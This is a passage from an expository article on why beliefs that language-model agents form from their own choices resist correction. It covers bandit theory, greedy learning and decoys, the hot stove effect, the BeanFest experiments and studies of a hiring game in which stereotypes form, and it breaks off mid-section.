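# Why beliefs that language models form from their own results resist correction

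## How a language model comes to believe something from its own results

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it call tools or make choices, read the results, and continue from there. Over a long task, much of the agent's information comes from the results of its own choices, and it draws conclusions from them. Some of those conclusions are false, and a false one can persist through much further experience. Psychologists and organisation theorists described the same thing in people long before language models existed, and much of the theory comes from their work.

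*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring game in which an agent fills vacancies in a town whose residents come from four villages it has never heard of. Suppose the agent has no information to help it choose a doctor, picks the applicant from the village of Tufa, and sees that the hire worked out. When the next doctor's post opens, that success is in the text the agent reads, so it picks the Tufa applicant again. After ten such posts, it has ten results for Tufa doctors, nearly all good, and none for doctors from the other three villages. Applicants from all four villages are equally able in the game, but the agent's record can't show this.

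The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, did not change between the first hire and the tenth. Only the text it reads before each answer grew longer. A change in behaviour that comes from this text, with no update to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action given what it has seen, whether or not anyone has written the rule down. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) writes the policy as A_t ~ π_θ(S_t, C_t), meaning that the action at step t depends on the present situation S_t and the accumulated context C_t, while the weights θ stay constant. If the agent gets better or worse at hiring over time, the growth of C must be the cause.

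But the policy also decides what goes into C. The agent sees how the people it hires turn out, but learns nothing about the applicants it rejects. Results that arrive only for the actions the current policy selects are *on-policy evidence*.

The simplest formal version of this situation is the *bandit* problem, which Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, says researchers have studied since 1933. In the version that Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave to language models in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, there are K options, called arms, and each arm a has an unknown average reward μ_a between 0 and 1. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one arm and receives 1 with probability μ_a and 0 otherwise. It tries to maximize its total reward, but never sees what the other arms would have given. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*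 (2026) contrasts this with full feedback, where the learner sees every arm's reward after each round. A bad first impression does little harm under full feedback, because the learner still sees results from the arm it neglects. Under bandit feedback, it has to pick that arm to learn more about it. Picking an arm to gain information, even though another looks better now, is called *exploration*. In the example, this would mean giving the next doctor's post to someone from an untried village. A *greedy* learner never explores and always picks the arm with the highest current estimate.

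### What counts as a belief

An *in-context belief* is an expectation that a language model draws from its context and that shows in its predictions, ratings or choices. This behavioural definition is enough for the question of correction, although it is still disputed whether language models have beliefs in the full philosophical sense.

There is fair evidence that capable models can be described as having beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they asked for sixteen different outputs, some of them probabilities and some decisions or bets. They tried to explain all sixteen with a single degree of belief between 0 and 1, requiring that a model become more likely to act on a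 claim as that number rises. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some of the outputs ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability accounted for over 90 per cent of the predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had happened to start on. A belief can therefore belong to a model together with a particular stretch of text, and another copy of the same model with different text in front of it may not share that belief. However, all the decisions in the study were one-off, and the models never saw the results of their own choices. The study therefore supports using the word "belief"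 for language models, but it doesn't test what happens to beliefs over a long run of choices.

A model can repeat a choice without believing it is the best one. An agent that picks ten Tufa doctors in a row might believe that Tufas make better doctors, but it might equally think the villages are equal and see no reason to switch, or simply be repeating its earlier choices. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) distinguishes greediness from *frequency bias*, a pull towards whichever action is most common in the context, and from a *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. Any of the three can produce the same run of choices.

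Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) show formally in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that if an agent's preferences may depend on anything in its situation, an observer can explain every pattern of action as preference, with no belief behind it. They therefore ask the agent for a probability in one context and a decision in another, and check two conditions. First, the stated probability should contain everything the agent knows about the matter, so that its decision reveals nothing further about the truth. Second, as the probability rises, the agent's choices should move towards actions with better outcomes if the claim is true. On clinical diagnosis tasks, the models did not fully meet the first condition, because their decisions revealed information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though the shortfall was small in the strongest models. A hiring agent's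 choices are therefore persuasive evidence of a belief when they agree with something else, such as its forecast of how an untried applicant would do.

### How results reach the next decision

To *unlearn* an in-context belief is to revise it in light of further results. Machine learning researchers also use the word for removing the influence of particular training data from a model's weights. That would not change the agent's belief about Tufa doctors, because the agent formed it on the job and it is in the text. Wu and colleagues similarly note that most of the effort to reduce bias goes into removing what a model learned in training, and little into what it picks up afterwards.

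Deleting the text of a result would remove the belief based on it, but developers work to keep that text, or at least its gist, because an agent that loses its earlier results is not much use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one call to a model shares nothing with the next unless somebody adds the earlier results to the next prompt.

The simplest way for an agent to keep track of its results is a running transcript of every action and result. Transcripts get long, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three ways of managing them. Compaction replaces what is in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can read at once, with a summary. Tool-result clearing drops old outputs that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record that the tool was called. Memory is a set of notes that the agent writes to outside storage and can use across sessions.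 Suppose the hiring agent's forty rounds are summarized as "Tufa applicants do well as doctors". The summary is true, but a reader can't tell from it that the agent never tried anyone else.

When a model's weights are fixed, its belief persists in the transcript, the transcript's summary and the notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents whose weights, as well as their context, keep changing after deployment. If a conclusion had reached the weights of such an agent, it would survive even if every note were deleted.

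### The central argument

A language model's early conclusions affect what evidence it sees later. If a few results, perhaps lucky or unlucky ones, lead the model to favour one option, it picks that option more often, and most of its later results concern that option. These results can raise or lower its opinion of the favoured option, but on their own they carry no information about the alternatives. A false belief about the alternatives can therefore last as long as the model keeps acting on it, even if the model makes no mistake in reasoning and gathers many more results from the favoured option.

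The argument predates language models. Learners who repeat what succeeded become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new or risky ones. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the *hot stove effect* and finds that slower or less precise learning weakens it. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term *learning trap* for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience.

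*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives a calculation in which a learner tends to underestimate an option only because it samples less after bad results. The option's payoffs average zero. The learner takes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative, and its final estimate is the average of them all. If the first two payoffs average +1, they sum to 2, the next ten add nothing on average, and the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner takes only one more payoff, and the expected estimate is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start is averaged with fewer later payoffs, so more of its error remains. With a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.141, and nearly 59 per cent of learners end up below the true value.

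Denrell's learner keeps sampling the option, but less often, like a firm that prefers one university's graduates and hires a few from another when it runs short. Its calculations are also correct. A learner that follows Bayes' rule, and so accounts for its sample size, does better because errors cancel out on average across many such learners. But when payoffs and expectations are normally distributed, most of these learners still end up underestimating the option. The errors that last are mainly underestimates because a learner keeps testing the options it rates highly and soon discovers if it overrated them.

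In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two older models hand arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. Over thirty runs of fifty rounds, the models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, a pattern called *lock-in*. In many runs they settled on the worse peer. With a gap that small, fifty rounds leave real doubt about which peer is better, so a wrong pick is understandable, but the models' failure to keep checking is harder to justify. This behaviour fits a belief formed from the models' own results, but because the study recorded choices rather than beliefs, it is stronger evidence of lock-in than of belief.

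Language models' stated beliefs can shift considerably in response to their context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 54.7 per cent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs and a 40.6 per cent shift in its behaviour after ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions. Just reading texts from the opposing side shifted 27.2 per cent of Grok 4's stated political beliefs. These results count against the explanation that models resist changing their beliefs regardless of what is in their context. The comparison is loose, because opinions on abortion or gun control differ greatly from estimates of who makes a good doctor. Still, it is a reason to examine what evidence reaches a model before examining how the model weighs it.

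### Where correction can fail

Any of four failures can prevent further results from correcting a false belief: the agent may never get them, they may look the same as they would if the belief were true, the agent may give them no weight, or they may no longer be available when it next makes a decision.

1. Evidence about the rejected option never arrives. This is the hot stove effect in its pure form, in which, as Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, put it, "belief-correcting information is never obtained". For a greedy learner the silence can be permanent, as bandit theory proves.

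2. Evidence arrives but fits both the belief and its rival. Let the belief be that Tufa doctors succeed 90 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent, and the rival that everyone succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Both predict each Tufa result equally well, so a thousand of them leave the odds between the two exactly where they were. In the hiring case this comes to the same thing as missing evidence. In other tasks the two come apart, since an agent guessing at a hidden rule can run a new test every round and still pick only tests that both rules would pass. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, draw the relevant contrast with an agent that studies a new material. It can try varied experiments in arbitrary order, or it can work out what each rival hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best tells them apart. Randomness gives variety, and variety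 may miss the one test that matters.

3. Evidence counts against the belief but gets little weight. A doctor from another village succeeds, and the agent treats it as a fluke. Some caution is right, because one result should not overturn ten, so the failure lies in moving less than the evidence warrants. Measuring that takes a yardstick. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) builds one for a different task by comparing each agent with a Bayesian policy that sees exactly what the agent sees, which separates agents that did not know from agents that knew and did not act.

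4. The conclusion outlives the record it came from. Once a summary or a stored lesson has replaced the forty rounds, a later session reads the verdict without the counts behind it. It cannot tell a finding that rests on forty varied trials from one that rests on two lucky ones, and has nothing to reweigh when a contrary result comes in.

The remedy depends on which of the four has failed. Pushing an agent to try neglected options supplies missing evidence, but it does little if the agent discounts that evidence. For each case that follows, from bandits and the hiring game to failed tool calls and self-written memory, we need to establish which one failed and how good the evidence for that is.

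## A learner that always picks the option that looks best

In the simplest case of a lasting false belief, a greedy learner chooses between two options, and a little algebra shows how often this false belief occurs.

### One unlucky result

Suppose option A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and option B 70 per cent, but the learner knows neither figure. Before seeing any data, it treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This starting belief is called a Beta(1,1) prior. After s successes and f failures on an option, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f) for its success rate. The learner tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher estimate. If the estimates tie, it repeats its last choice.

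With probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, A succeeds on its trial and B fails. A's estimate is then 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so the learner picks A. B's estimate stays at 1/3 because the learner gets no new results from B. The learner will go back to B only if A's estimate falls below 1/3.

That happens when 3(1 + s) < 2 + s + f, or f > 2s + 1, where s and f count A's successes and failures. We can track this with a running score, 2s − f, which rises by 2 with each success on A and falls by 1 with each failure. The score is 2 after A's first success. The two estimates tie at −1, and the learner returns to B at −2, so the score has to fall by four points before the learner switches.

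Let r be the chance that the score ever falls one point below its present level. A's next trial fails with probability 0.4, which lowers the score by one point immediately. Otherwise the score rises by two, and to end up one point lower it must then fall three points, one at a time, each with chance r. So r = 0.4 + 0.6r³. One solution is r = 1, but it doesn't apply here because the score rises by 0.8 per trial on average and so may never fall below its present level. Dividing out the root r = 1 leaves r² + r − 2/3 = 0, which gives r ≈ 0.457. The chance of ever falling four points is r⁴, or about 4.4 per cent.

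In the other 95.6 per cent of runs that begin this way, the learner never tries B again. These runs make up about 17 per cent of all runs, and in each of them the learner loses an average of a tenth of a success per round for as long as the task lasts. The learner corrects itself even less often than the 4.4 per cent suggests, because when it does go back to B, one more failure there sends it straight back to A.

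The more experience the learner has with A, the less likely it is to return to B. Over half of the 4.4 per cent comes from runs in which A fails four times in a row right after its first success. If A has instead succeeded in 18 of its first 30 trials, exactly its true rate, the score is 24 and would have to fall 26 points before the learner returned to B. The chance of that is about one in 700 million. By then the learner has a very good estimate of A, and the better that estimate is, the less likely the learner is to try B again.

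The same argument works for any success rate p of option A above 1/3, with r² + r = (1 − p)/p. At 1/3 or below, the score has no upward drift, and the learner is certain to return to B sooner or later. Some values for higher rates are:

| True success rate of A | Chance that the learner ever returns to B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.6% |
| 60% | 4.4% |
| 70% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

B's true success rate does not appear in the calculation, since the learner isn't sampling B. If both options succeed 90 per cent of the time, the chance that the learner returns to B is about 1 in 10,000. It loses nothing by staying with A, but it still believes that B succeeds one time in three. The same is true of an agent hiring from equally able villages. The better its Tufa doctors do, the longer a bad first impression of another village will last.

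The learner's inference is correct. Given the prior, 1/3 is the right estimate for an option that has failed once. The learner is also appropriately unsure about B, giving a 16 per cent chance that B succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. But a greedy policy compares only the average estimates, so this doubt never affects a choice.

### How general the failure is

For decades, bandit researchers knew that greedy learning fails in some simple cases and assumed that it fails much more widely. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that it does fail for a broad class of learners. They describe a line of customers choosing between two products. Each customer reads all the earlier reviews, picks the product that looks better, leaves a review of 0 or 1, and never comes back, so nobody has a reason to experiment to help later customers. The mathematics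 is the same for a single agent that rereads its whole transcript before each choice.

The customers start with N₀ reviews of each product. Each customer gives each product an index, a number that may lie anywhere within √(η/n) of the product's average rating, where n is the product's number of reviews. The customer picks the product with the higher index. With η = 0, the index is the average, and the customer is greedy. A larger η lets a customer be optimistic or pessimistic, give recent reviews extra weight, favor one product, or draw the index at random from the range. Customers may differ in how they behave.

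Let Δ be the gap between the two products' true success rates. If those rates are not too close to 0 or 1, and N₀ is large enough compared with η, then the probability that no customer ever picks the better product is at least of the order

√((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−O(η + N₀Δ²)),

where O hides a constant factor. The number of customers, T, does not appear in this expression. Expected regret is therefore at least Δ times this probability times T, and it grows in proportion to T. Good bandit algorithms keep it to the order of log T. For greedy customers and a small gap, the bound is of the order of 1/√N₀. So a hundred times as many initial reviews lowers it only tenfold, as long as the gap is small enough for those reviews to leave the better product in doubt.

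The proof combines two chance events, both of which occur in the worked example. First, the better option's early results are worse than its true average. Second, the worse option's running average never falls below a certain level. These events concern different options, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply. For cases with very few initial reviews, Banihashem and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, in which a limited number of customers may still try the better product before everyone abandons it.

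An optimistic learner reduces the problem by adding a bonus of √(η/n) to each option's average, where n is the number of results from that option. Options with few results get a larger bonus, but the bonus does not grow while an option is neglected, because its n does not change. If the option's early results fell short by more than the bonus can cover, it stays neglected. A higher η makes such a shortfall exponentially rarer, but any fixed η leaves a fixed chance of it. A standard algorithm called UCB1 avoids this by setting η in proportion to log T, where T is the planned length of the run, so the chance of failure shrinks as the planned run gets longer.

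Moderate randomness fails for a similar reason. A customer who draws each product's index at random from its allowed range will sometimes pick the product with the lower average. But once the two ranges no longer overlap, the customer always picks the same product. Pessimism of any strength gives much the same bound as always picking the product with the higher average.

A small share of strongly optimistic customers can greatly reduce regret. Suppose each customer has a probability q of being optimistic to at least degree η, while the rest may behave in any way that a wider limit η_max allows. For a given gap, regret is then at most on the order of T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η_max/q, where Ω again hides a constant. The optimists keep trying the better product until it has enough reviews, and everyone else reads those reviews and follows. If the optimists' η is on the order of log T, even one optimist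 in every hundred customers brings regret down to the order of log T. A single agent can do the equivalent by judging the neglected option very optimistically on occasional rounds, but this only works if the result goes into the record that the agent reads on all the other rounds.

Even a learner with accurate prior beliefs may never try one of the options. Suppose the true success rates come from the distribution that the learner believes in, and that before seeing any data it expects option 1 to beat option 2 by a margin D. Banihashem and colleagues show that a greedy learner then has a probability of at least D of never trying option 2. The proof tracks the expected margin until the learner first picks option 2, or until the end if it never does. A Bayesian cannot predict which way its own expectation will move, so the margin at the stopping point still averages D. That margin is zero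 or less in runs where the learner picks option 2 and at most 1 in the other runs, so the average can only reach D if the other runs have a probability of at least D.

In the worked example, the margin after the first two trials is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so before its third choice the learner could calculate that it has at least a one in three chance of never trying B again. The exact probability under its own beliefs is about 82 per cent, but a greedy learner would pick A anyway.

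### False beliefs that predict their own results

So far, A's results have carried no information about B. But agents often know something about how their options are related, which might let them learn about one option from another. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when this is enough to keep a greedy learner from getting stuck on a worse option.

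The learner starts with a set F of reward functions that includes the true function f*. Each function is one possible account of the world and gives an expected reward for every option. Before each choice, the learner uses least squares to find the function in F that best fits its results so far, then picks the option with the highest expected reward under that function.

Let a* be the best option under f*. Slivkins and colleagues call another function f_dec in F a *decoy* if its own best option, a_dec, satisfies

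f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*).

A decoy is a function in F under which an inferior option looks best and which gives that option's true expected reward. A problem is called *self-identifiable* if, given F, learning the true expected reward of any inferior option would be enough to tell that the option is inferior. This holds exactly when the problem's true function has no decoy in F.

Their theorem for finite sets F covers every case. If the problem is self-identifiable, a greedy learner's expected regret grows no faster than log t, where t is the number of rounds, whatever results it starts from. If there is a decoy, and the learner starts with one result for each option, there is a positive probability that it picks the decoy's option in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to t.

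In the worked example, A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent. The learner's belief settles at 60 per cent for A and 33 per cent for B, which makes it a decoy. The learner therefore picks A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, as both the belief and the true rates predict, so the learner can't discover from A's results that it is wrong about B.

Most other false beliefs get corrected. A learner that thinks A succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or that B succeeds 95 per cent of the time, will pick that option and find out that it doesn't. The learner's results won't contradict a false belief that correctly predicts the outcomes of the actions it leads the learner to choose, even if the belief is badly wrong about everything else.

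A problem can have a decoy even when the agent knows a lot about the problem's structure. Suppose an agent sets two switches, x₁ and x₂, each to +1 or −1, and the average payoff is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the best setting has both switches at +1 and pays 0.75. An agent that knows the formula but believes the weights are 0.125 and −0.125 sets the first switch to +1 and the second to −1, and expects 0.25. Its average payoff is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so its forecast is correct on average, but it earns only a third of what it could. Slivkins and colleagues use this construction, flipping the sign of the smallest weight, to show that almost every linear problem of this kind has a decoy. They reach similar conclusions for problems in which similar options have similar payoffs, and for those in which the payoff is a polynomial.

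The theorem guarantees only that getting stuck is possible. Its lower bound on the probability of getting stuck shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows, and also shrinks as the differences between the functions in F get smaller, so the bound can be tiny. In the worked example, however, the learner gets stuck in about one run in six.

### Where greedy learning works

A greedy learner does well if it knows what the two success rates add up to. If they sum to 1.3 and A succeeds 60 per cent of the time, B must succeed 70 per cent of the time, so every result from A is also evidence about B. If an unlucky start leads the learner to choose A, the results from A will eventually show that B is better, and the learner will switch.

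Variety in the cases can also help. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a description of each case before it chooses, as an employer sees applicants' test scores. Suppose the expected reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's features, with the same unknown weights for all options. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists if each option's features vary in every dimension, independently of the other options' features. Whatever policy the learner follows, its choices then produce enough evidence to identify all the weights, even if it never explores deliberately. Small variations are enough in principle, but the learner improves more slowly when they are smaller.

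Variety doesn't help if one option has a feature that no other option shares. Results from the other options then give no information about that feature's weight, so a decoy can exist. In the hiring example, coming from a particular village is such a feature. However much Tufa applicants vary in age, training and test scores, hiring them won't show how coming from another village affects an applicant. Variety also usually doesn't help if the learner can assume only that similar cases have similar rewards. To draw conclusions about options it hasn't tried, the learner needs a formula that links them to the options it has tried.

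Banihashem and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that greedy learning can also do well when very many options are nearly optimal. A learner that wrongly gives up on one good option is then likely to settle on another that is almost as good.

Greed itself contributes little to these successes, because any algorithm succeeds in a self-identifiable problem if it stops picking an option once the evidence shows that option to be inferior. Still, exploring has practical drawbacks. It makes the person being served now worse off for the benefit of later ones, and it makes a system more complicated to build. Slivkins and colleagues also cite large-scale experiments with mixed results, and greedy learning performed well in some of them. The risk of being greedy depends largely on whether an agent can learn about the other options from the results of its favoured one.

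### Why low estimates outlast high ones

The belief that lasted in the worked example was an underestimate, as is typical. Denrell and March's hot stove effect follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a greedy learner can choose between a sure option, which always gives a reward of 0.4, and a risky option, which gives 1 or 0 with an unknown success rate. The learner starts with a uniform prior over that rate and tries the risky option once.

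If the risky option's true success rate is 0.7, its first trial fails with probability 0.3. If it fails, the learner's estimate is 1/3, which is less than 0.4, so it takes the sure option. Taking the sure option gives it no new information about the risky one, so its estimate stays at 1/3 and it never tries the risky option again.

If the risky option's true success rate is 0.3, the first trial succeeds with probability 0.3. After a success, the estimate is 2/3, so the learner picks the risky option again. As results accumulate, the estimate moves towards 0.3 and eventually drops below 0.4. On average this takes between ten and twelve more trials.

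The two misleading starts are equally likely, and their initial estimates are wrong by the same amount. But the learner loses 0.3 per round indefinitely if the estimate is too low, and only 0.1 per round for about eleven rounds if it is too high, because only the high estimate leads it to keep sampling the option. An estimate that is too high can also go uncorrected if it is still lower than the favourite's, but this does no harm because the option really is worse.

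The bias doesn't depend on any tendency to dwell on bad news. Denrell and March offered it as an alternative explanation for the caution and resistance to change that people usually attribute to character or culture. They also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but makes learners spend longer on options that really are bad.

*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) extends the argument to how people judge each other. People tend to seek out those they like, so a bad first impression reduces contact and lasts longer than a good one. A bad impression is more likely to change if the two people meet often anyway, for instance as neighbors. People could therefore come to think less well of outsiders than of their own group just because they meet outsiders less often.

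### An experiment with beans

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) tested this asymmetry with a computer game called BeanFest. Players had to survive in a world that contained only beans, which differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took 10 away. Players who refused a bean learned nothing about it. The researchers arranged the beans so that no simple rule, such as "more speckles are better", separated the good from the bad.

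In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly, but only 61 per cent of the good ones. During the game they had learned to refuse more of the bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed.

That result alone would also fit the idea that people pay more attention to losses. The second experiment, with 208 students, separated the two explanations. Half the players saw what the beans they refused would have done. Such information about what an unchosen option would have yielded is called *counterfactual feedback*. If players remembered losses better, the gap should have remained even with this feedback. Instead, it disappeared for the players who got the feedback and was large for those who didn't. Whether the instructions were worded in terms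 of winning points or not losing them made no difference.

Two further experiments changed how willing people were to take a chance. In one, some players gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while others gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73 per cent of the beans and the second 63 per cent. The gap between good and bad beans was much smaller in the group that accepted more, but it did not vanish.

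The last experiment comes closest to testing a false belief formed early on. Before playing, 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about whether round beans with few speckles were good or bad. Some of them got a false note. Players wrongly told that the beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as players who had been correctly warned. When the false note described the beans as bad, players mostly kept refusing them throughout the game, and they did far worse than any other group at classifying them at the end.

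This is good evidence that missing feedback preserves false beliefs in people, because the gap disappeared when the researchers changed the feedback directly. But missing feedback doesn't explain everything they found. Players also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, even when they had seen the result of every bean. In the last experiment, the false warning still affected people's final answers after the researchers controlled for how many of the beans they had eaten. Fazio and colleagues suggest that some players relied on the advice regardless of what they had experienced. So the effect also came partly from how people weighed the evidence they had.

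Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, found the same asymmetry in a small neural network trained on the bean task. When the network received feedback on every bean, it classified all of them correctly. When it received feedback only on the beans it accepted, it still avoided 17.5 of the 18 bad beans on average, but it accepted only 12.6 of the 18 good ones. The network had no fear of losses and no selective attention, so neither is necessary for the effect. Unlike in-context learning, however, its training changed its weights.

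In a second study, Eiser and colleagues added randomness, so that the network occasionally ate a bean it rated badly. The gap remained until they also gave the network a constant push towards eating, even when it had plenty of energy. All ten networks had survived without this push, but with it they had to run nineteen to get ten survivors, because the other nine ate too many bad beans early on and ran out of energy.

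### Permanent lock-in and slow correction

A greedy learner never picks B while its estimate of A is higher. Denrell's learner is in a better position because it keeps sampling an option it dislikes, and each new sample can improve its belief about that option.

Whether such a learner ever finds out the truth depends on how quickly its chance of trying B falls. If the chance in round t is 1/t, the expected number of tries grows without limit, so the learner will eventually collect as much evidence as it needs. If the chance is 1/t², the expected total is only about 1.6 tries, even over an infinite run, and a false belief may well be permanent.

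In a task of ordinary length, it may matter little whether a learner is stuck for good or only slow to correct itself. If the learner tries B with probability 1/t in round t, it can expect about 4.5 tries in fifty rounds, about three of them in the first ten, and only about 7.5 in a thousand rounds. Correction that is certain in the long run can therefore easily come after the agent has finished its work. For the same reason, no experiment of limited length can show that lock-in is permanent. Choi and colleagues found language models staying with one peer for most of a fifty-round run, but the models could have been stuck for good or just very slow to check the other peer.

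The theorems also rest on assumptions that language models may not meet. Experiments are needed to determine whether models behave greedily, but even a model that strongly favours the best-looking option differs from these learners in several ways.

A language model usually picks its answer by random sampling, so an option it rates poorly may still have a small chance of being picked, however strong the evidence against it. The theorem of Banihashem and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of randomness, because their customers never pick an option whose whole range lies below the other's. A model that samples might therefore correct itself slowly where a greedy learner would stay stuck. But the chance may be too small to matter, and it disappears if developers set the model to always give its most probable answer.

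The theorems also assume that the learner's estimates stay reasonably close to the averages in its record. A model that miscounts, or gives too much weight to one vividly described failure, could rate an option far lower than its results justify. It could also rate a neglected option too highly and try it again when a more careful learner would not.

The learners in these proofs keep every result, but Denrell and March found that learners who recall their experience less reliably are more willing to try new and risky options. By that reasoning, a model that loses the record of B's one failure might go back to B. A note that B is bad, kept without the number of times B was tried, would keep the model away from B.

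Finally, a language model knows a great deal from its training, whereas the learner in the worked example knew nothing that connected A with B. A model might reason that doctors from neighbouring villages probably went to the same medical school, and so treat the success of Tufa doctors as evidence that the others are good too. That would give it the kind of structure that can rule out decoys. However, the positive results of Slivkins and colleagues hold only if the truth is among the possibilities that the learner considers. If a model assumes that doctors' ability differs between villages, it may never consider that the villages are all equal, and a problem that is safe for a well-informed greedy learner may then not be safe for the model.

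## The hiring game, played by people and by language models

A learner can underrate an option just because the learner rarely tries it. When the options are groups of people, this error is a stereotype. Psychologists designed the hiring game to see whether people form stereotypes this way about groups that don't differ. They also asked players afterwards what they thought of the groups, so the human results are a useful standard for judging those of language models.

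### People in an invented town

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai et al. (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,404 participants in total. In the first, 399 people visited the fictional Toma City, home to four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player asked a member of one group for help with a small business and earned a point, worth one cent, if that person helped. Some players chose whom to ask, while for others the program picked partners at random, ten from each group. At the end, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 a person from each group would earn them a point.

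The key comparison involved 100 players for whom every group helped 90 per cent of the time. Players who picked their own partners chose their favourite group about 22 times and their least favourite about five times. On average, they put the favourite's success rate at 86 per cent and the others' at 67, 57 and 42 per cent. Players with random partners gave estimates of 93, 88, 83 and 76 per cent. Sorting anyone's four estimates from high to low produces some gap, so the effect of choosing is the difference between the 44-point gap for players who chose and the 17-point gap for those who didn't.

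The second experiment had 2,005 participants and found a smaller effect, with gaps of 32 and 22 points. It also tested whether people had to make the choices themselves to form the belief. Some participants only watched a replay of another player's choices and results, and their estimates still ended up 35 points apart, so seeing an uneven sample was enough. In both experiments the errors were mostly underestimates, as Denrell's argument about neglected options predicts.

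Players did better when the groups really differed. With success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent, those who chose for themselves found the best group and estimated the rates more accurately, though they still misjudged the groups they had met least.

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) turned this into a hiring game. Its 1,310 participants advised the mayor of Toma City on 40 vacancies, drawn from twenty jobs. The jobs fall into four types, which people associate with both competence and warmth (such as doctors), competence only (lawyers), warmth only (childcare aides) or neither (janitors). Applicants from every group had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job. A comparison group watched the mayor hire at random.

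Participants who did their own hiring distributed the jobs less evenly, and afterwards rated the groups as further apart in trustworthiness and competence. One of them mostly hired Aimas for jobs like doctor, Tufas for jobs like lawyer, Wekis for jobs like childcare aide and Rekus for jobs like janitor. This person then described Aimas as warm and competent, Tufas as competent but cold, Wekis as warm but incompetent, and Rekus as neither warm nor competent. Many participants showed much weaker patterns. But people did apply their conclusions to similar jobs. For example, someone who had seen Rekus succeed as custodians would also hire them as cashiers and dishwashers. Participants made similarly uneven choices when they imagined hiring new applicants.

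Stratification can arise without poor reasoning. Bai and colleagues simulated the game with *Thompson sampling*, an algorithm that handles exploration well. In each round it draws one plausible success rate for every group from its current beliefs and picks the group with the highest draw. A group it has little data on sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying neglected groups, unlike a greedy learner. It still distributed jobs less evenly than people did. The entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was 0.645 lower than under random hiring, compared with 0.476 lower for people. An agent that stratifies more than people do is therefore not necessarily reasoning worse.

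### The game for language models

Wu and colleagues gave language models almost the same game and presented the results in July 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. The instructions describe Toma City, the twenty jobs and the reward of one point for each good hire, and they present the four groups as ancestral villages. Every candidate again has a 90 per cent chance of success.

The researchers tested sixteen models: two or more generations each of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and two *reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. They asked the other models either to answer directly or to reason first. For each model and type of prompt, they ran the 40-round game 30 times, with the jobs in a new order each time. They call the strongest model they tested from each family a frontier model, and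 these all date from 2024 or 2025.

Their main measure is the *stratification index*:

SI = E_r[ H(U_J) − E_g[ H(p_g,r) ] ]

Here p_g,r is the distribution of village g's hires over the four job types in run r, U_J is an even distribution over those types, and E_g and E_r are averages over villages and runs. H is entropy in bits, which is 0 if all of a village's hires are in one job type and 2 if they are spread evenly over all four. The index therefore runs from 0, when every village gets an even mix of jobs, to 2, when each village gets only one type.

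*Between-group divergence* measures how much the villages differ from each other within a run:

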